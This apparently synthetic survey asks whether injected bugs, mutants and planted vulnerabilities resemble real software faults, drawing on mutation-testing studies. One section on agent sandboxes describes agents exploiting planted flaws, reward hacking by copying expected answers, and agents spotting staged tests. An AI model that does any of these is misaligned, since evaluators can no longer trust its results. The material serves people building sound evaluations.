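# Whether Injected Bugs and Vulnerabilities Resemble Real Faults

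## What it means for an injected fault to resemble a real one

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately putting defects into working software, usually to see how well a test suite, bug-finding tool or reviewer catches them. *Reliability growth models* (Vallée, 2025) dates an early form to 1972, when Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting known errors in a program before testing and using them to estimate how many unknown ones it held. The method works only if the planted errors are representative of the accidental ones, and researchers have argued about that condition ever since.

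A real fault is a defect that entered a program by accident during development. Security researchers often call it an organic bug. An injected fault is one that somebody added deliberately, by hand, with a tool or with a language model.

### Mills's estimate

The idea came from counting animals. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, gives an example in which biologists tag 1,000 chub and return them to a lake, and fishermen later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones. The fishermen caught one in twenty of the tagged chub, so they presumably also caught one in twenty of the untagged chub, which means the lake held about 6,000 untagged chub.

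*Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) gives the estimated total of real faults in a program as *f*/*r*, where *f* is the number of real faults that testing finds and *r* is the share of seeded faults it finds. For example, a program might have 50 real faults and 20 seeded ones. If testers find 20 of the real faults and 16 of the seeded ones, *r* is 0.8 and the estimate is 20/0.8, or 25. A manager who trusted this estimate would think that five real faults remained, when 30 do.

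The estimate came out at half the true number because the seeded faults were easier to find, not because of an arithmetic error. Testing caught 80 percent of the seeded faults and only 40 percent of the real ones. In general, if testing finds a share *p* of the real faults and a share *q* of the seeded ones, the estimate is about *p*/*q* times the true number. The testers can measure *q*, but to measure *p* they would need the total number of real faults, which is what they are trying to estimate.

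*Fault-Based Testing* compares the same problem to counting fish. You can't use tagged chub to estimate the number of trout unless trout are just as easy to catch. A biologist could tag some trout instead, but a tester who has found a real fault cannot forget it and search for it again. In *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, Farr (1983) called the equal distribution of seeded and real errors "an impossible assumption to check", especially late in development, when only subtle errors remain.

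Farr also describes Rudner's way round the problem, which doesn't require anyone to invent faults. Two teams test the same program. If one finds *n* faults, the other finds *r*, and *k* faults appear on both lists, the estimated total is *nr*/*k*. But few organisations can pay for two teams, and a fault that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other too, which increases the overlap and again makes the estimate too low.

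Zhu and colleagues wrote that artificial errors are generally much easier to find than a program's own. An earlier experiment, reported in Knight and Ammann's *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors* (1985), had more mixed results. A summary of the work, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, describes 17 Pascal programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. The experimenters made 24 versions of each program, 408 in all, with one seeded error in each. They measured how hard an error was to find by the mean time before a version failed.

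Some seeded errors were very hard to find, and so were some of the programs' own errors. The summary cites this as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. But Mills's estimate requires a given round of testing to catch the same share of each kind, and those shares can differ even if both kinds range from trivial to nearly invisible. Two other assumptions failed. Errors of the same kind were not equally hard to find, and errors interfered with one another. Occasionally, a seeded error corrected an existing one.

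### Why researchers inject faults anyway

Mills wanted to estimate how many faults a program contained, but most later researchers have wanted a set of faults on which to compare testing methods. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) gives three reasons why real faults are difficult to use for this: real programs of a suitable size with real faults are hard to find, they take work to prepare because the experimenter needs both a faulty and a corrected version, and they often contain too few faults for a statistically meaningful result.

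Working examples of real vulnerabilities, the faults an attacker can use, are still scarce in security research. The public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a CVE number has a great many entries, but these are descriptions rather than working examples. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites one benchmark whose builders processed roughly 2,500 sources and 448 CVEs and kept 23 cases with functioning exploits. It also cites a finding that 78.9 percent of CVEs have no public proof of concept (an input or program that demonstrates the flaw). Labels can also be wrong, because some dataset builders mark every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable, although a fix may change harmless functions too.

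Whoever injects a fault knows its line and cause, and often an input that triggers it. A rule-based tool can produce thousands of such faults, and another laboratory can apply the same rules to repeat the experiment. Injected faults can be less realistic, however. Nong and colleagues report that hand-built suites of artificial vulnerabilities had reliable labels by construction, but that detectors spotted those vulnerabilities more easily than real ones.

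### Mutants, and what it takes to kill one

Mutation testing is the most common systematic form of fault injection. Suppose a courier charges 5 euros for a parcel of up to 10 kilograms and 2 euros for each kilogram beyond that:

```
def fee(weight):
    if weight <= 10:
        return 5
    return 5 + 2 * (weight - 10)
```

Three tests check that the function returns 5 euros for a 4-kilogram parcel, 5 for a 10-kilogram parcel, and 9 for a 12-kilogram parcel. We then run the tests on four copies of the function, each with one small change.

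| Change | 4 kg (should be 5) | 10 kg (should be 5) | 12 kg (should be 9) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `>` | −7 | 5 | 5 | killed |
| `5 +` becomes `5 -` | 5 | 5 | 1 | killed |
| `2 *` becomes `2 +` | 5 | 5 | 9 | survives |
| `<=` becomes `<` | 5 | 5 | 9 | survives |

Each changed copy of the program is called a mutant. The rule that makes it, such as "replace one arithmetic operator with another", is called a mutation operator. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant.

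One survivor, which changes `2 *` to `2 +`, is a genuine fault that the tests miss by luck, because two times two equals two plus two. A fourth test with a 15-kilogram parcel kills it, because the original charges 15 euros and the mutant 12. The other survivor, which changes `<=` to `<`, affects only a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms. Both branches return 5 for that parcel, so the mutant is equivalent to the original and no test can kill it.

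The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that a test suite kills. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (Panichella and Liem, 2021) defines it the same way. Here the original three tests kill two of the three mutants, and adding the fourth test raises the score to three out of three. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so experimenters approximate. For instance, Andrews and colleagues treated a mutant as equivalent if no test in a large pool killed it.

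The first mutant in the table looks plausible in form but is a poor substitute for a real fault. It charges minus 7 euros for a small parcel, which a programmer would probably notice within minutes. For this reason, *Fault-Based Testing* counts a mutant as useful only if it behaves differently from the original on at most a small fraction of the tests.

### The two hypotheses behind mutation testing

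A test suite's ability to catch an injected fault, such as a swapped plus sign, matters only if it helps predict whether the suite will catch real faults. Two hypotheses connect injected faults to real ones in this way, and both go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) quotes this wording from 1978. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) states the hypothesis precisely. Either a program *P* computes the function *f* that it should compute, or some program in Φ, the set of programs close to *P*, computes *f*.

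The meaning of the hypothesis depends on what counts as close. On a strict reading, one application of a mutation operator should be enough to turn the corrected program into the faulty one. Stein and colleagues think that is too strict and would also accept a chain of several small changes. Both readings require most real faults to involve only small differences in the program's text, even when the misunderstanding behind them is deep.

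The coupling effect is the claim that tests which uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones. Budd and colleagues treat the mutants as a small subset of Φ, so the question is whether tests that distinguish *P* from every mutant also distinguish it from everything else in Φ. The intuition in *Fault-Based Testing* is that a complex change amounts to several small ones, and a test that catches one of them will usually catch the whole change. This requires that the small changes rarely hide each other's effects. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce call this hiding fault masking in *The Theory of Composite Faults*.

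Budd and colleagues proved the effect for decision tables, a very restricted kind of program that lists combinations of yes-or-no conditions and the actions each combination triggers. Their proof assumes, among other things, that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. Under these assumptions, tests that kill every mutant of a table also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. The result can fail if two rules share a set of actions. They give an example of two four-condition tables that agree on eight test inputs but differ on another, even though those eight inputs kill every mutant of one of the tables.

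There is no such proof for ordinary programs. *Hints on Test Data Selection* presented the coupling effect as an empirical principle, with no hope of a proof. Evidence from mutants alone does not settle whether the effect holds. Zhu and colleagues describe experiments in which tests that killed single mutants also killed most double mutants, but they note that the relation between double mutants and complex faults remained unclear.

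A real fault is coupled to a mutant when tests that kill the mutant also reveal the fault. Suppose the courier firm refuses parcels above 30 kilograms, but the programmer forgot to include that rule in the function. A mutation operator can't alter the rule because the program has no code for it. The four tests kill every mutant in the table that any test could kill, but none uses a parcel heavier than 15 kilograms, so they don't reveal the missing rule. This fault is therefore not coupled to those mutants. Researchers have to measure how often real faults are coupled to mutants.

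### Five kinds of resemblance

Andrews and colleagues remarked that whether a fault is realistic is ultimately a subjective judgment. That is true if "realistic" is used as a single term, but most of the judgment becomes measurable once we separate the different things people mean by it.

One way an injected fault can resemble a real one is in form, meaning that it is the same kind of edit, of about the same size, in the same kind of place. The competent programmer hypothesis is largely a claim about form.

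Two faults can also resemble each other in their failures, when the same tests expose both. Coupling concerns this kind of resemblance, which does not require the faults to look alike.

An injected fault can also resemble a real one in how hard it is to detect. Andrews and colleagues measured how easy a fault is to detect as the fraction of tests in the pool that catch it. Mills's estimate requires only that injected and real faults be equally hard to detect on average. But difficulty depends on the search method, and a fault that is hard to find with random tests may be easy for a person reading the code.

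Someone choosing between two tools may not care how closely injected faults resemble real ones, as long as the tool that does better on injected faults also does better on real ones. Injected faults could be far too easy and still preserve the ranking, if they were too easy for every tool alike. But they do not always preserve it. Nong and colleagues cite work in which the ranking of vulnerability detectors inverted from one benchmark suite to another.

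Finally, an injected fault may have a tell, a feature that reveals somebody planted it. A tell might be a variable name that no one on the project would choose, or a check missing from one function when all the neighbouring functions have it. Tells make no difference to an ordinary test suite, but a suspicious reader can notice them.

An injected fault can be as hard to trigger as a real one without resembling a mistake a programmer would be likely to make. For example, a parcel locker might be meant to accept any weight from 1 to 10,000 grams. If a programmer types `<` instead of `<=`, the locker turns away a parcel of exactly 10,000 grams. A researcher who wants an equally rare fault could take a correct copy of the program and add a line that turns away a parcel of exactly 7,919 grams. Each fault affects one weight in 10,000, so a tool that tries 1,000 weights at random will find either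 one about one time in ten.

The injected fault is a poor imitation in every other respect. It adds a new special case, whereas the real fault is a mistake in an existing comparison, and a different test exposes it. A second tool that tries only the limits and their immediate neighbours always finds the real fault and never finds the injected one, so the two tools rank in opposite order on the two faults. Any reviewer who sees the number 7,919 will also question why it is there.

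### Why sandbox builders plant faults

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and edit code. An agent sandbox is an isolated environment where developers test or train agents. It is typically a code repository with a command line and some tools. Nong and colleagues point out that human developers used to review a model's output before acting on it, but coding agents increasingly change repositories directly. They cite one measurement in which one in five agent runs contained an insecure action, with no attacker present. Evaluators therefore want to watch what an agent does, and they need an environment with tasks for it to do.

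Builders plant code flaws, misconfigurations and shortcuts. They plant a flaw in the code to see whether the agent finds it, and whether it then repairs, reports or exploits it. A misconfiguration, such as a password file that every account can read, gives the agent access that nobody meant to give it. A shortcut lets the agent pass the task's check without doing the task as intended, for example by copying the expected answers from a folder it can open. Taking a shortcut like this is called reward hacking.

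Builders plant flaws for much the same reasons as software testers do. They know what the flaw is and can score the result, they can give every agent the same opportunity to exploit it, and they don't have to wait for a flaw to arise by accident. Because the flaw is isolated, an agent that exploits it also harms nobody.

The kind of resemblance a builder needs depends on what the test measures. A test of skill, such as whether an agent can find and fix vulnerabilities, mainly needs injected faults that are as hard as real ones and rank agents in the same order. A test of conduct is more easily undermined by signs that the situation is staged. If an agent leaves a password file alone because it looks like bait, the test hasn't shown what the agent would do with a real one. Experiments are needed to determine whether models can recognise a staged environment.

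## Do tests that catch mutants also catch real faults?

The most direct way to compare mutants with real faults is to run the same tests on both. An experimenter takes a program whose developers have fixed some faults and puts each fault back to make a separate faulty copy. A mutation tool makes mutants of the corrected program, and the experimenter records which tests fail on each faulty copy and each mutant. If mutants are good substitutes, test suites that catch more mutants should also catch more real faults.

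Early experiments had few real faults to work with. Daran and Thévenod-Fosse (1996) used a C program of about 1,000 lines with 12 faults and examined the program's internal state as well as its output. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) report in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that 85 percent of the corrupted states produced by mutants in that experiment matched those from real faults.

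Andrews and colleagues studied eight programs in 2005, but only one, a 5,905-line C program called Space, contained real faults, 38 in total. Tests detected mutants and real faults at about the same rate, and the researchers concluded that mutants made by rule are similar to real faults. Faults seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

The result for hand-seeded faults conflicts with the older view that artificial errors are easier to find. This may be because people who write faults for a testing experiment avoid the obvious ones. People who plant faults by hand can make them either easier or harder to find than real faults.

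Namin and Kakarla (2011) repeated the work on Space with the same 38 faults and a different mutation tool, and found only a weak correlation between killing mutants and revealing faults. Both teams had controlled for test suite size, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, and one program with 38 faults was too little evidence to settle the question. Namin and Kakarla also tried five small Java classes in which graduate students had seeded the faults, and found a considerably stronger correlation.

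### 357 faults in five Java programs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, assembled a much larger set of real faults. They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, 321,000 lines in all, and found 1,179 revisions that developers had marked as bug fixes. They discarded revisions that would not compile, faults that no test could reproduce, and fixes they could not separate from unrelated changes. They published the remaining 357 faults as a database called Defects4J.

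They then made 230,000 mutants with Major, a tool that replaces constants and operators, alters branch conditions and deletes statements. Major mutated only the classes that each fix had changed, because mutants elsewhere would have obscured any difference between test suites.

Developers who fix a fault usually add or strengthen a test so that it fails on the old code and passes on the new. Just and colleagues call this a triggering test. They compared the developers' test suite with and without it. If the triggering test killed a mutant that the rest of the suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

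By this measure, 73 percent of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute, explains part of that figure. A test that reaches new code will often kill mutants there simply because no earlier test had run them. Of the 480 triggering tests, 222 increased coverage, and 94 percent of those killed new mutants, with an average of 28 each. Of the 258 that reached no new code, only 59 percent killed any new mutants, and the average was two.

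A typical real fault therefore had very few mutants that behaved like it, out of the several hundred the tool made for it. The experiment also had no comparison group of tests that developers wrote for other reasons. Some of those tests would also have killed a new mutant, so not all of the 73 percent is evidence of a special link between mutants and faults.

The remaining 95 faults were not coupled to any mutant, and Just and colleagues examined each one. Better mutation operators could have imitated 32 of them. In 12 cases the tool would have had to delete a statement such as `return` or `break`, which mutation tools usually don't do, probably because the deletion can stop Java code from compiling. In six cases the programmer had swapped two arguments of the same type, and in five the programmer had left out an argument.

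No obvious operator could have produced the other 63:

| What was wrong | Faults |
|---|---|
| The algorithm was incorrect or too simple | 37 |
| The program contained code that it should not have had | 7 |
| The code called a similar but wrong method | 5 |
| A mistake mattered only in its particular context | 4 |
| A calculation overflowed, underflowed or mishandled an undefined number | 4 |
| The code broke an assumption that a library relied on | 3 |
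| One specific value was wrong | 3 |

One of the numerical faults was a check on whether `u * v` equalled zero. The programmer should have checked whether either number was zero, because the product of two non-zero numbers can come out as zero when it does not fit in the space the machine allows. One specific-value fault was a table of character codes that had the entry for Ë where Ê belonged. A tool that changes values at random would almost never make that swap.

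A rule could in principle imitate a call to the wrong method, but the tool would have to replace every call with every alternative that compiles, which would produce too many mutants to manage. Wrong algorithms, by far the largest group, are a more basic problem because small fixed rules produce few mutants that behave like them.

### How to calculate coupling

Researchers define coupling in several ways, and the same mutant and real fault can be coupled under one definition but not under another. Suppose a program has ten tests. Tests 1 to 5 detect only the mutant, test 6 detects both the mutant and the real fault, test 7 detects only the real fault, and tests 8 to 10 detect neither.

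Containment is the share of mutant-killing tests that also reveal the fault, which here is 1/6. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of tests that detect both the mutant and the fault divided by the number that detect at least one of them. Seven tests detect at least one, so the overlap is 1/7. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) use both measures in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* and call containment "coupling strength".

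Containment depends on the direction of the comparison. In the other direction it is 1/2, because half of the tests that reveal the fault also kill the mutant. Containment can also be high when the two faults differ substantially. If test 6 were the only one that killed the mutant, containment would be 1, even though test 7 reveals the fault and does not kill the mutant. And if a real fault makes nearly every test fail, almost any mutant will have high containment.

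In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a mutant as coupled to a real fault if at least one test detects both. They also use the Ochiai coefficient, which is the number of tests that detect both, divided by the square root of the product of the number that detect the mutant and the number that detect the fault.

| Measure | Calculation for the ten tests | Result |
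|---|---|---|
| Containment | 1 shared test / 6 that kill the mutant | 0.17 |
| Overlap | 1 shared test / 7 that detect either | 0.14 |
| Ochiai coefficient | 1 / √(6 × 2) | 0.29 |
| At least one shared test (Wang and colleagues) | test 6 detects both | coupled |
| A triggering test kills something new (Just and colleagues) | tests 1 to 5 already kill the mutant | not coupled |

The last row follows from how Just and colleagues built their suites. Before anyone noticed the fault, the suite would have contained only the eight tests that miss it. Five of those already kill the mutant, so neither test 6 nor test 7 adds a kill. A coupling rate of 73 percent under this rule can't be compared directly with one of 50 percent under another, especially as Just and colleagues report a percentage of faults while other studies report a percentage of mutants.

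### Larger collections and a company's own code

Laurent and colleagues (2022) revisited the question with an expanded version of Defects4J. According to Ahmed and colleagues, coupling rates remained high across the wider range of projects and fault types.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) uses evidence from Google, where a mutation tool runs during code review. When a programmer submits a change, the tool mutates the changed lines that tests already execute, with at most one mutant per line. It shows the programmer and the reviewer up to seven surviving mutants per file, and the programmer can then write tests to kill them. The data cover 14.7 million mutants from more than 660,000 code changes over six years.

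Researchers looked back at high-priority faults that Google's programmers had fixed, and checked what the mutation testing tool would have shown when the faulty change was reviewed. They found that it would have reported a surviving mutant that the tests from the later fix kill. A programmer who had written a test for that mutant might have caught the fault before it entered the code. This is a more practical way to examine coupling than a laboratory comparison, but it assumes that the programmer would have acted on the mutant and written a similar test.

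The records also suggest that mutants change how people test. The more often the tool had reported mutants in a file, the more test code developers changed along with that file (rank correlation 0.9). For files where developers saw only coverage results, the correlation was −0.24. The number of new mutants that survived also fell over time. But projects chose whether to join, so some of the difference may come from teams that already cared about testing.

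Petrović and colleagues also found that tests usually kill either most of the mutants on a line or hardly any. Making ten mutants of one line therefore provides little more information than making one. A mutation score based on thousands of mutants can represent far fewer independent observations.

### The effect of suite size

A large test suite usually kills more mutants and reveals more real faults than a small one. The two counts can therefore rise together even if mutants have no connection to real faults.

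Suppose each test has a 5 percent chance of killing a certain mutant and, independently, a 5 percent chance of revealing a certain fault. A suite of 10 tests then has a 40 percent chance of revealing the fault, and a suite of 50 tests has a 92 percent chance. The chances of killing the mutant are the same. In an equal mix of small and large suites, 76 percent of the suites that kill the mutant also reveal the fault, compared with 46 percent of the suites that don't kill it. Killing the mutant seems to predict revealing the fault, but only because large suites are more likely to do both. The relationship disappears among suites of the same size.

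Just and colleagues had controlled for coverage but not for size. Besides the coupling analysis, they generated 35,141 test suites with automatic tools and compared the suites that revealed a fault with those that missed it. For 182 of 194 faults, the revealing suites had significantly higher mutation scores, even on code that both suites executed. But the suites varied widely in size. Those generated by EvoSuite averaged 68 tests, while those generated by Randoop averaged nearly 7,000 in one of the summaries.

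 The objection has less force against the 73 percent coupling figure, because the suites behind it differ by a single test.

Papadakis and colleagues tested the objection on 231 of the Defects4J faults and 68 faults from four C programs. They combined the developers' tests with many generated ones and drew 10,000 suites of random sizes for each fault. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75, in line with the earlier results. They then held suite size fixed, drawing 10,000 suites at each size, and the correlation fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. The drop was similar for Java and C.

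In a statistical model, mutation score helped explain fault detection even after accounting for suite size, and suite size helped even after accounting for mutation score. Papadakis and colleagues also ranked suites of equal size by mutation score and compared the top tenth with the whole group. The top suites were significantly more likely to reveal the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. The average gain in the probability of detection was 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for C.

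Mutation score can correlate only weakly with fault detection even if detection rises sharply at the highest scores. For half the faults, the closest mutant had an Ochiai similarity of at least 0.9, but only about 1 percent of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5. When two suites have middling scores, the difference between them mostly reflects mutants unrelated to the fault. A suite that kills nearly all the mutants has to kill the few relevant ones too.

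Chekam and colleagues (2017) had found the same pattern in 61 real faults from C programs. Among test suites of the same size, a higher mutation score went with better fault detection only once the score was already high. They also addressed a weakness of most experiments, which make mutants from the corrected program, a version that a tester looking for an unknown fault does not have. Papadakis and colleagues reported that the coupling of mutants changed little between the faulty and the corrected versions.

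An experimenter who compares two test-writing tools on mutants should therefore give both the same number of tests and be cautious about small differences in the middle of the scale. Removing mutants that carry no information also helps. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) still uses mutants as a proxy for real bugs, but keeps only those that pass the project's own tests and that at least one newly written test can kill. This excludes trivial mutants and most equivalent ones, but doesn't establish that the rest behave like real faults.

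### Mutants written by language models

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models, which can propose any edit, produce mutants closer to real faults than rule-based tools, which can make only the changes on their lists. They used 851 real Java faults, 605 from Defects4J and 246 from programming contest entries. They compared two rule-based tools, Major and PIT, with several learned ones, including three methods of prompting large language models. In their own method, LLMut, they showed the model six real bugs from another collection and asked for one mutant per line.

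Wang and colleagues measured what they call the real bug detection rate, using faults that were already known. A fault counts as detected if the tests that reveal it also kill at least one of the mutants. The average rate was 76.47 percent for the language-model methods and 44.15 percent for the rule-based tools.

The averages hide large differences between tools. These are the results for the two rule-based tools and for the three prompting methods with the same model, DeepSeek-V3, in percent:

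| Tool | Faults with a matching mutant | Mutants that share a failing test with the fault | Mutants that fail exactly the fault's tests | Mutants that compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT (rules) | 40.1 | 23.5 | 10.1 | 100 |
| Major (rules) | 66.9 | 38.9 | 9.6 | 97 |
| BugFarm | 58.9 | 48.0 | 10.0 | 77.5 |
| LLMorpheus | 69.3 | 52.0 | 11.8 | 68.1 |
| LLMut | 91.1 | 50.8 | 11.2 | 77.6 |

PIT made 16 times as many mutants as Major, so any average weighted by the number of mutants is close to PIT's score. Wang and colleagues elsewhere give the rule-based average as 41.64 percent, which is what this weighting produces. A fairer comparison is between the best tool of each kind, which are 24 points apart. BugFarm did worse than Major even though it uses a language model. LLMut with a small open model, StarChat, matched only 38.5 percent of the faults.

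Memorised bugs don't explain GPT-4o's advantage over Major. The Defects4J faults date from 2006 to 2019, so they might have been in the models' training data, but the contest entries date from March to June 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. With the LLMut prompt, GPT-4o produced a matching mutant for 208 of the 246 contest faults (85 percent), while Major did so for 138 (56 percent).

The advantage depends heavily on the measure, though. For every tool in the table, about 10 percent of mutants fail exactly the same tests as the real fault. The tools differ more in the column for shared tests, partly because mutants from language models break more tests. Tests killed about 75 percent of LLMut's mutants and 52 percent of Major's. Among the killed mutants, 68 percent of LLMut's shared a failing test with the fault, compared with 75 percent of Major's.

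LLMut does better when every fault counts equally, regardless of how many mutants were made for it, with an average Ochiai similarity of 59.8 percent against 35.5 percent for Major. The clearest improvement is that a good language model with a good prompt can produce a suitable mutant for many faults that the rules miss. However, a randomly chosen mutant from the model still has only about a one in ten chance of being an exact behavioural match.

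Language models also produce more unusable mutants than rules do. Across the study, the share that failed to compile was 32.73 percentage points higher, the share of duplicates 9.38 points higher and the share of equivalent mutants 3.64 points higher. A compiler automatically rejects the mutants that fail to compile, but equivalent mutants are more trouble because a person may have to inspect them.

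Newer models can also write mutants that target gaps in a particular test suite. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, a short Python function and its tests, and asked for a subtle bug that the tests would all miss. They then used a much larger hidden test suite to check whether the change was a genuine fault.

When the models could see the tests, 87.7 percent of their mutants on one set of problems and 79.1 percent on another passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The rates were 12.2 and 23.0 percent when the models could not see the tests, and 4.4 and 5.7 percent for a rule-based tool. The visible suites were small, averaging about eight tests per problem in one set and three in the other.

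Kiele and colleagues did not compare their mutants with real faults, so their results don't show whether mutants that evade known tests resemble real faults. The mutants were also no subtler than those from the other methods, as measured by the share of hidden tests they failed. The models had found gaps in the visible tests, which is useful for planting faults that an existing suite will miss. The prompt forbade arbitrary "magic numbers", like the 7,919 grams in the parcel-locker example.

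### Faults in deep-learning programs

In deep learning, a neural network's behaviour depends on both the training script and the data. A real fault might be an unsuitable activation function in the script or a batch of wrong labels in the data. Some mutation tools imitate such faults by changing the script or the data before training. Others change the trained network, for example by shuffling some of its weights or disabling a neuron. The second approach is much faster because it avoids retraining. Ahmed and colleagues cite comparisons in which it was about 61 and 150 times faster.

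They compared the two approaches on 86 real faults. Training involves chance, so the same test input may expose a mutant after one training run and not after another. They therefore trained each version five times and calculated each input's killing probability, the share of runs in which the original network classified the input correctly and the altered one did not.

Let *m* be this probability for the mutant and *f* the probability for the real fault. Adding over all inputs, the two measures become:

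- containment = Σ min(*m*, *f*) / Σ *m*
- overlap = Σ min(*m*, *f*) / Σ max(*m*, *f*)

If every probability is 0 or 1, these are the same measures as before, and the ten-test example again gives 1/6 and 1/7.

Mutants made before training had the higher median containment for 56 of the 86 faults and the higher median overlap for 64, counting ties in their favor. The differences were statistically significant and held across most types of mutation. The match was still far from exact. Most pre-training operators had a median containment above 0.5, with the best at about 0.6, but the median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. High containment with low overlap means the real fault disrupts many more inputs than the mutant does.

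Part of the gap in overlap may come from the tools' settings, because the post-training tool kept only mutants that passed a quality threshold of 0.9, which would tend to exclude severe ones. The overall result still makes sense, since a mistake in a training script affects everything the network learns afterwards, and editing a few finished weights does not reproduce that. By the same reasoning, planting a misconfiguration in a server's setup script and running the script would be better than changing one setting on the finished server.

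### Same failures, different code

All of these measures use test results, so they cannot distinguish two faults that fail the same tests. In the courier's fee function, for example, a programmer might forget that the basic price includes the first 10 kilograms and write `5 + 2 * weight` for heavier parcels. A mutation tool might instead change `weight - 10` to `weight + 10`. Of the tests at 4, 10, 12 and 15 kilograms, both versions fail only those at 12 and 15, so containment and overlap are both 1.

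The programmer's version is an ordinary oversight. The mutant adds 10 kilograms to the weight of every heavy parcel, which would puzzle a reviewer. The two are still interchangeable for comparing test suites.

People who read mutants apply standards that test results don't capture. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović and Ivanković, 2021) reports that developers at Google at first judged 85 percent of the mutants they saw to be unproductive, meaning not worth acting on. They weren't judging whether the mutants looked like a colleague's mistakes, and a mutation score measures neither quality. Google's tool now skips code such as logging statements, where mutants rarely lead to a useful test.

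The builder of an agent sandbox can therefore use mutants to grade an agent's tests, if the mutants behave like real faults and the agent never sees the altered code. But an agent that reviews or repairs code does see it. To tell whether a planted fault would pass for a programmer's mistake, the builder has to compare the edit itself with those in records of real bugs.

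## How injected faults compare with records of real bugs and misconfigurations

A project's history contains its bug fixes, and undoing a fix restores the original fault. If the fix added a missing check, an injector has to delete code to imitate the fault. Researchers can therefore compare injected faults with real ones by size, type and location.

### The size of a real fix

In *Mutations* (2014), Gopinath, Jensen and Groce compared fixes from more than 5,000 GitHub projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. They removed comments and formatting, then compared successive versions of each file token by token. A token is the smallest unit of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. To identify bug fixes, they trained a classifier on 4,000 changes they had labelled by hand. It was right about 79 percent of the time on 800 others.

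The size of a change here is the average of the number of tokens added and the number removed. Bug fixes had a mean size of 4.2 to 4.5 tokens, depending on the language, whereas nearly all mutation operators change a single token. A minority of large fixes raises the mean, and the median was two or three tokens. Real faults therefore tend to be larger than mutants, but most are still small.

The type of change differs more than the size does. Fixes that touch one place in one file ought to look most like mutants. They break down as follows, in percent, with a few rarer kinds left out:

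| Change made by the fix | C | Java | Python | Haskell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds tokens, matching no standard operator | 29.9 | 33.1 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Replaces tokens, matching no standard operator | 21.7 | 19.0 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Removes tokens, matching no standard operator | 12.2 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 18.7 |
| Swaps one variable for another | 15.9 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Changes a constant | 11.9 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
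| Swaps one binary operator for another | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first three rows add up to about 65 percent in C, Java and Python, and 80 percent in Haskell. The textbook mutation, which turns a plus into a minus, matches fewer than 1 in 100 of these fixes in every language.

The classifier mislabelled about one change in five, so some of these "fixes" are other kinds of changes. Stein and colleagues add that programmers often mix unrelated edits into a fix, which makes the fault look bigger than it was. But the fixes that Gopinath and colleagues had labelled by hand were even larger, averaging 6.5 to 10.7 tokens, so the classifier's errors probably don't explain the gap between mutants and real faults.

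### Rebuilding real bugs from small changes

Stein and colleagues tested whether a real fault is equivalent to several mutations combined, using 397 bugs from five Java projects, involving 471 changed files. They converted the corrected and faulty versions of each file into syntax trees, which represent the structure of code, and searched for a sequence of mutations that turned one into the other.

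The 11 default operators of the PIT tool exactly reproduced 14 of the 471 file changes, each with a single mutation. Adding five more flexible operators, including one that could delete any method call and one that could swap any name for another valid name, raised the total to 27, or 6 percent. Some of these took up to four mutations.

Most of the failures weren't due to complicated bugs. Often the faulty version contained a method call or an `if` block that the corrected version lacked. A tool can easily delete a call, but to add one it must choose among all the program's methods and all the places the call might go. Stein and colleagues estimate that, with better operators, 40 percent of the bugs would need at most four mutations and 80 percent at most 20. They got these figures by doubling the length of mutation chains that had got about halfway to the real bug. The estimate is optimistic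 because the missing half consists of edits their operators could not make.

Mutation operators can be improved by using code from the project itself. In *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2016) swapped a variable for another of a compatible type, a method for another that takes the same arguments, and a number or text string for one used in a similar context elsewhere in the project. Such swaps can recreate some real faults exactly. In a date library, a programmer had written `setLoc[2]` instead of `setEn[2]`. In a mathematics library, a programmer had called `getPct`, which returns a percentage, instead of `getCumPct`, which returns a cumulative percentage.

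When Allamanis and colleagues added the tailored mutants to the usual ones, 8 percent more real faults were coupled to some mutant, or 14 percent more counting only mutants on the lines that the fix had changed. This took about four times as many mutants. That is a serious drawback for mutation testing, where every mutant has to run, but not for someone who wants to plant one credible fault and can pick the pair of names that a colleague would be most likely to confuse.

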